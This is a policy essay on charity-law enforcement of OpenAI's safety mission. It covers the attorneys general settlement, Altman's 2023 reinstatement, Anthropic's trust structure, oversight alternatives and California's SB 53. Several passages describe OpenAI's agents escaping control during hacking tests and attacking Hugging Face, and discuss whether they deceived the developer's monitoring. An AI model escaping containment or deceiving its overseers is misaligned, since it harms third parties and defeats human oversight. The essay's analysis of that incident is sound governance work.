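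Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research lab, argued in a GeekWire column during the Musk trial that the attorneys general had settled for political reasons. He wrote that both offices "had standing, resources, and jurisdiction", but that suing would have set them against OpenAI (which he called history's most valuable private company), its main investor, and a federal administration whose industrial policy was to dominate AI. Etzioni disclosed that he was a retained expert for the plaintiffs in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft.

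Etzioni also doubted that the nonprofit control the attorneys general had preserved was worth much. When the board fired Altman in November 2023, employees and investors forced it to reverse the decision within five days. He regarded this as a test that nonprofit governance had failed, and thought the attorneys general should have acted on the result.

The pressures Etzioni describes existed, but he cites no evidence that either attorney general wanted to sue and backed down because of them. Ordinary legal caution explains the settlement at least as well. A suit would have relied on a vague charitable purpose, in courts that usually defer to directors, and the attorneys general might have won nothing. The settlement secured safety commitments that a judge might never have ordered, and Etzioni grants that the defence of these concessions has some merit. California's later suit also counts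 against his explanation, since the company was no less powerful by then.

His complaint that the deal escaped judicial review is more persuasive. If the attorneys general had needed a court's approval, they would have had to explain why they accepted these terms and what they gave up to get them. An internal memo showing that a superior rejected a recommendation to demand more, for fear of losing jobs or angering Washington, would be evidence that politics changed the outcome. Without such evidence, the case for political influence rests on incentives.

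### Pressure to do too much

Politics can also push an attorney general towards enforcement. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, presented his suit as the first by a state against OpenAI and its chief executive, and he wants to hold Altman personally liable. Bonta's office titled the announcement of its own suit *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). Suing OpenAI plainly has political benefits as well as risks, although the publicity doesn't make either suit unjustified.

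Interested parties also want the attorneys general to act. In 2026 the Economic Security Project publicised a call from the EyesOnOpenAI coalition for Bonta to revisit his agreement before OpenAI's stock market listing. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware* (2026) reports that OpenAI urged both offices in April to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior". A competitor's complaint may be sound, but an office with little technical expertise will find it hard to tell a real danger to the Mission from an attempt to hinder a rival.

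The breadth of the Mission makes this worse, because an attorney general could present a demand for local investment, or for changes to how ChatGPT discusses politics, as benefiting humanity. Brody notes that private parties rarely have standing to challenge an attorney general who overreaches, and that charities usually prefer settling quietly to fighting in court. OpenAI can afford better lawyers than most charities, but a company preparing to sell shares to the public has good reason to settle quickly, even when the demand has little to do with its charitable purpose.

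Brody thinks regulators should concentrate on directors who enrich themselves and avoid second-guessing a board's business judgement. By that principle, Fisher should have left the Hershey sale alone. Applied strictly to OpenAI, it would also keep the attorneys general out of many decisions about whether a model is safe, because those decisions often depend on judgement. The safety rule in the restructuring agreements gives them a narrower reason to intervene, and a judge can reject a claim brought under it that is really about local jobs.

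## What charity law does not reach, and what could replace it

The attorneys general could enforce a charitable purpose against only one frontier developer, even if they had ample staff, AI experts and no local politics to worry about. That developer would still depend on investors and employees who can take their money and skills elsewhere.

### Which developers charity law covers

Charity law binds a developer only if it is a charity or a charity controls it, so it does not bind Google or Meta, which are ordinary for-profit companies. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware. According to *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024), Delaware law expects directors to put shareholders' returns ahead of safety if the two conflict, although the business judgment rule leaves cautious managers a lot of room. An attorney general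 can sue Google for deceiving its customers, but not for neglecting a duty to humanity, because Google has no such duty.

Anthropic, the maker of Claude, founded by former OpenAI researchers, is a closer comparison. It is a Delaware PBC whose stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity", which is about as broad as the Mission. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of share that lets its trustees elect most of the board, much as Class N does for the OpenAI Foundation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned stock market listing, describes the trustees as financially disinterested.

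The two structures differ in who can enforce them in court. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by Anthropic's outside lawyers, describes the Trust as a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose and has no particular beneficiaries. The company and groups of stockholders who have held enough shares for long enough can enforce its terms. The paper mentions no role for an attorney general. If the trustees appointed directors who ignored safety, the right to complain would belong to the company and its investors, whose commercial interests the Trust is supposed to balance.

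Under the 2023 terms, a large enough majority of stockholders could also amend the Trust without the trustees' consent. The required majority grows over time, and Morley and colleagues describe the provision as a failsafe for stockholders. The planned listing would add a single share carrying 50.1 per cent of the vote on general shareholder matters, held by a company owned by the seven co-founders. Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. In early October 2026, loops (2026) noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the trust agreement was not public.

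Anthropic's founders may care more about safety than any attorney general does. But if they changed their minds, the Trust's terms would give the public no way to object. Founders of future AI companies will probably choose a purpose trust over a charity, because only a charity comes with a state enforcer.

### Would restraining one developer make AI safer?

McDonnell and Rozenshtein argue that caution at OpenAI or Anthropic does no good if their competitors race ahead. That claim is too strong when the danger is an accident at one company. For example, better containment at OpenAI would have protected Hugging Face in July regardless of what Google was doing.

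Their argument works better for long delays. If OpenAI holds back a model for a year, customers, researchers and investors may move to its rivals, and the rivals may hurry to take advantage. Suppose that five developers, including OpenAI, each have an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6 per cent. If an attorney general halves OpenAI's risk, the total falls to about 8.7 per cent. But if the other four hurry in response and their risks rise to 2.25 per cent each, the total returns to about 9.6 per cent.

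These numbers are invented, and rivals might react more or less strongly, but the example shows that a small reaction can cancel the benefit of restraining one company. Charity law is therefore most useful for precautions that delay OpenAI only slightly, such as securing its test environments. A long pause would need a rule that also binds its competitors.

### What Altman's dismissal proves

Etzioni treats the 2023 reversal of Sam Altman's dismissal as a failure of nonprofit control. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, drew a similar lesson in Fortune on the day of the Musk verdict. He wrote that "the capital won" when the board's charter conflicted with OpenAI's need for money.

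Fan and Nguyen (2025) reconstruct what happened in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*. On Friday 17 November, the board fired Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. It also removed Greg Brockman as chairman, and he resigned the same day. By Saturday, the board reportedly wanted both men back, under pressure from investors and employees. On Monday, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research lab there, and nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees threatened to join them unless the board reinstated the pair and resigned. Both men returned on 22 November.

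Money was clearly part of this. Microsoft could afford to hire almost the whole company, which made the employees' threat credible, and many employees had a financial stake in OpenAI's success. But in their letter, the employees also accused the directors of incompetence and of undermining the Mission. The letter does not show how many signed out of loyalty to Altman, how many to protect their shares, and how many because the board had barely explained why it fired him. A for-profit board that fired a popular chief executive this abruptly might have faced the same revolt.

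The board's defeat was also incomplete. Adam D'Angelo, who was on the board when it fired Altman, kept his seat, and Altman and Brockman did not immediately get theirs back. The chair of the Safety and Security Committee testified that the committee has since delayed releases without provoking a similar backlash.

Foundation-owned companies, which are common in Denmark, provide broader evidence. McDonnell and Rozenshtein report that studies generally find them as profitable as comparable companies, often with somewhat less risk and more long-term stability. There is less evidence on their social performance, but it is also fairly favourable. So nonprofit control can work, although probably few of these companies have needed outside money as quickly as OpenAI does.

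The 2023 case therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Etzioni and Gadinis draw. A nonprofit board will struggle to use its most drastic power when most of the staff are ready to leave and a rich partner is ready to hire them. Better enforcement would not change that, because even if a court had kept the directors in office, it could not have ordered 670 people to keep working for them.

### Alternatives to the attorneys general

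Six alternatives would change different parts of this arrangement.

| Proposal | Developers covered | Main powers | Who pays | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal case | OpenAI under tax law; any developer under antitrust law | Penalise insiders, end tax exemption, challenge anti-competitive conduct | Taxpayers | It punishes the restructuring but leaves safety alone |
| Specialised charity regulator | Charities and, through them, companies they control | Demand documents, remove trustees | Taxpayers | It lacks AI expertise |
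| Monitoring paid for by the charity | OpenAI | None of its own; gives the attorneys general expert advice | The OpenAI Foundation | OpenAI withholds information |
| Court review of safety decisions | Potentially any company | Hold a board liable for a careless process | Companies and litigants | Good paperwork hides a bad decision |
| Mandatory board safety committee | AI startups | Audit, and advise the board | Companies | The board ignores the advice |
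| Safety statute such as California's SB 53 | The largest developers | Require published safety plans and incident reports | Companies and the state | Narrow definitions leave out serious incidents |

Etzioni wants a federal case involving the IRS, Congress's tax-writing committees and the antitrust agencies, mainly to deter the next AI lab from converting a charity into a company. The IRS can tax insiders who take excessive benefits from a charity, or revoke the charity's exemption. These powers suit the conflicts of interest that critics describe in *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a review of the first year under the restructuring agreements. Altman, for example, holds more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI, and the House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation. But revoking the exemption would take money from the Foundation without making any model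 safer. Antitrust agencies protect competition, and more competition could worsen the race between developers.

England and Wales have a specialised regulator, the Charity Commission, which ministers cannot direct and which does not answer to local voters. Under the Charities Act 2011 it can open an inquiry, demand documents, suspend or remove trustees and appoint an interim manager, and charities can challenge many of its decisions before a tribunal. An American equivalent would avoid the local incentives that shaped the Hershey case. However, the Act generally bars the Commission from running a charity itself, so it could not make a board's routine decisions about testing. A regulator used to overseeing village halls and hospices would also have to build AI expertise from almost nothing. It would cover no more frontier developers than the attorneys general do now.

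UCLA law professor Jill Horwitz suggests a smaller change, based on her research into mergers between nonprofit and for-profit hospitals. In Axios' *OpenAI governance opens it to state AG pressure* (2025), she said oversight "should be funded by the entity, because the entity has all the money". California could do this without a new statute if OpenAI agreed to extend the clause that already makes the Foundation pay for expert reviews of major transactions.

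Gadinis doubts that Congress or regulators can keep up with AI, so he wants courts to examine how companies make safety decisions. A company would record the expert advice it received, who made each decision, and why. Senior officers would be accountable when a model crossed a capability threshold. The company would also audit its own compliance and report to an independent board committee. He calls this a "social business judgment standard" and compares it to the way courts already review how a board sold a company or fired its chief executive.

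Like the safety rule in the restructuring agreements, this standard would spare judges from deciding what benefits humanity. It would also have been useful after the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI would have needed to record who allowed testing to resume and on what advice. But Gadinis does not explain who would sue. Under ordinary corporate law, the plaintiffs would usually be shareholders, who may be happy with a risky decision that makes money. A board could also follow every required step and still release a dangerous model.

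Fan and Nguyen would amend state corporate law to require every AI startup's board to have a safety committee, modeled on the audit committee of a listed company. Its three independent directors, all experts in AI safety, would commission audits and recommend a compliance framework to the full board. As they describe it, the committee could not halt a release, so it would be weaker than OpenAI's existing safety committee. The rule would not cover Google or Meta, which are not startups. Fan and Nguyen also suggest that a venture capital association publish the list of candidates, which would give the investors' lobby some influence over who supervises the companies they invest in.

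OpenAI's experience suggests that independent directors are hard to get even when an agreement requires them. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for doing so in California's agreement, the Foundation appointed its second director without a seat on the PBC's board, Paul Christiano, who has a background in AI safety. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sat on the PBC's board as well, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

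### Why SB 53 did not require a report

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, already covers the largest developers, whatever their corporate form. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires safety frameworks, internal governance, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, as Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it.

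A committee analysis from the California State Assembly sets out four kinds of incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, except in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour

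OpenAI lost control of its agents, but there were no reported injuries and the damage to Hugging Face was not a catastrophe in the law's sense, so deception is the only remaining ground. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The exclusion is arguably narrower, because it covers tests designed to elicit deception and OpenAI was testing hacking. Even so, the state would have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and not simply exploited a software flaw it had missed. The deception must also demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

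The injury requirement came from late amendments, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. An earlier press release from the office of State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, listed major cyberattacks and loss of model control among the incidents developers would have to report. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous AI safety bill, and he signed this one only after legislators softened it in response to industry objections. Wiener told KQED that he still considers the law strong and that more work remains.

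The public might have learned little from a report anyway, because the California Legislature exempted incident reports from the state's public records law. Removing the injury requirement for loss of control would easily close the reporting gap. After the attack, OpenAI wrote to Newsom calling for shutdown controls and independent audits under SB 53.

A more basic weakness is that SB 53 relies mostly on disclosure. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that a federal law should forbid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks and let agencies set binding standards. Charity law goes further than SB 53 on this point for the one company it covers, because the Foundation's committee can stop a release.

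### Federal law in December 2026

Congress had not passed a comprehensive frontier AI law by early December 2026. By September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate or promote the industry (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). One, the FRONTIER Act, could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI, according to *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026).

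Much of the argument is about pre-emption, by which federal law overrides state law. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a framework that would pre-empt state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported a safety group's complaint that the framework did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Democrats will control both chambers from January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the election, though they think it could lead to a federal standard.

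Federal pre-emption of state AI laws could make charity law more important. Charity law applies to hospitals as well as AI companies, so a federal clause aimed at state AI statutes might override SB 53 but leave intact the powers of the attorneys general over the Foundation. A broader clause covering any state action on AI safety would give OpenAI grounds to challenge the safety terms of the restructuring agreements.

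The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust law, has begun to use its existing powers. Its investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies became public on 30 September, a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*). On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents. An unnamed source cited in Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) said that each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy, and that the agency planned to make executives testify.

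Such demands gather evidence for a possible lawsuit and are not findings of wrongdoing. The inquiry already covers Anthropic, which charity law does not cover. But it focuses on consumer protection, and a developer can run a reckless internal test without misleading or injuring any customer.

### Charity law as a supplement

Defenders of charity law can accept all these limits and still want to keep it. McDonnell and Rozenshtein, writing before the restructuring, make a similar case for unusual forms of corporate governance in general. Regulators may know much less than the companies they supervise, and may come to serve those companies' interests. Developers can move abroad. A board with a public purpose is already inside the company, and can act before legislators have agreed on a definition.

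The Hugging Face attack partly supports this reply. SB 53 did not require a report, but the Foundation's directors still had duties that covered the tests, and California already had a right to quarterly meetings with senior PBC staff. Neither prevented the attack, but investigators can ask about both, which they could not do at Google.

McDonnell and Rozenshtein also suggest ways for regulators to encourage better governance. Companies with an approved structure could get government contracts or more freedom in designing their safety tests. A stricter version would require every AI developer to hold a federal charter, which a regulator could revoke for unsafe behaviour. The regulator might also appoint one or a few directors. A charter could impose an enforceable public purpose on Google, Meta and Anthropic as well as OpenAI, and would reduce the competitive disadvantage of being cautious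 within the United States. It would not bind developers abroad, and the regulator would still need the technical staff that state charity offices lack.

Lighter regulation is the riskier idea. McDonnell and Rozenshtein themselves warn that unusual governance structures could give regulators a false sense of security. If Congress relaxed a testing rule for OpenAI because a charity controls it, the public would rely on duties that no court has yet enforced against the company.
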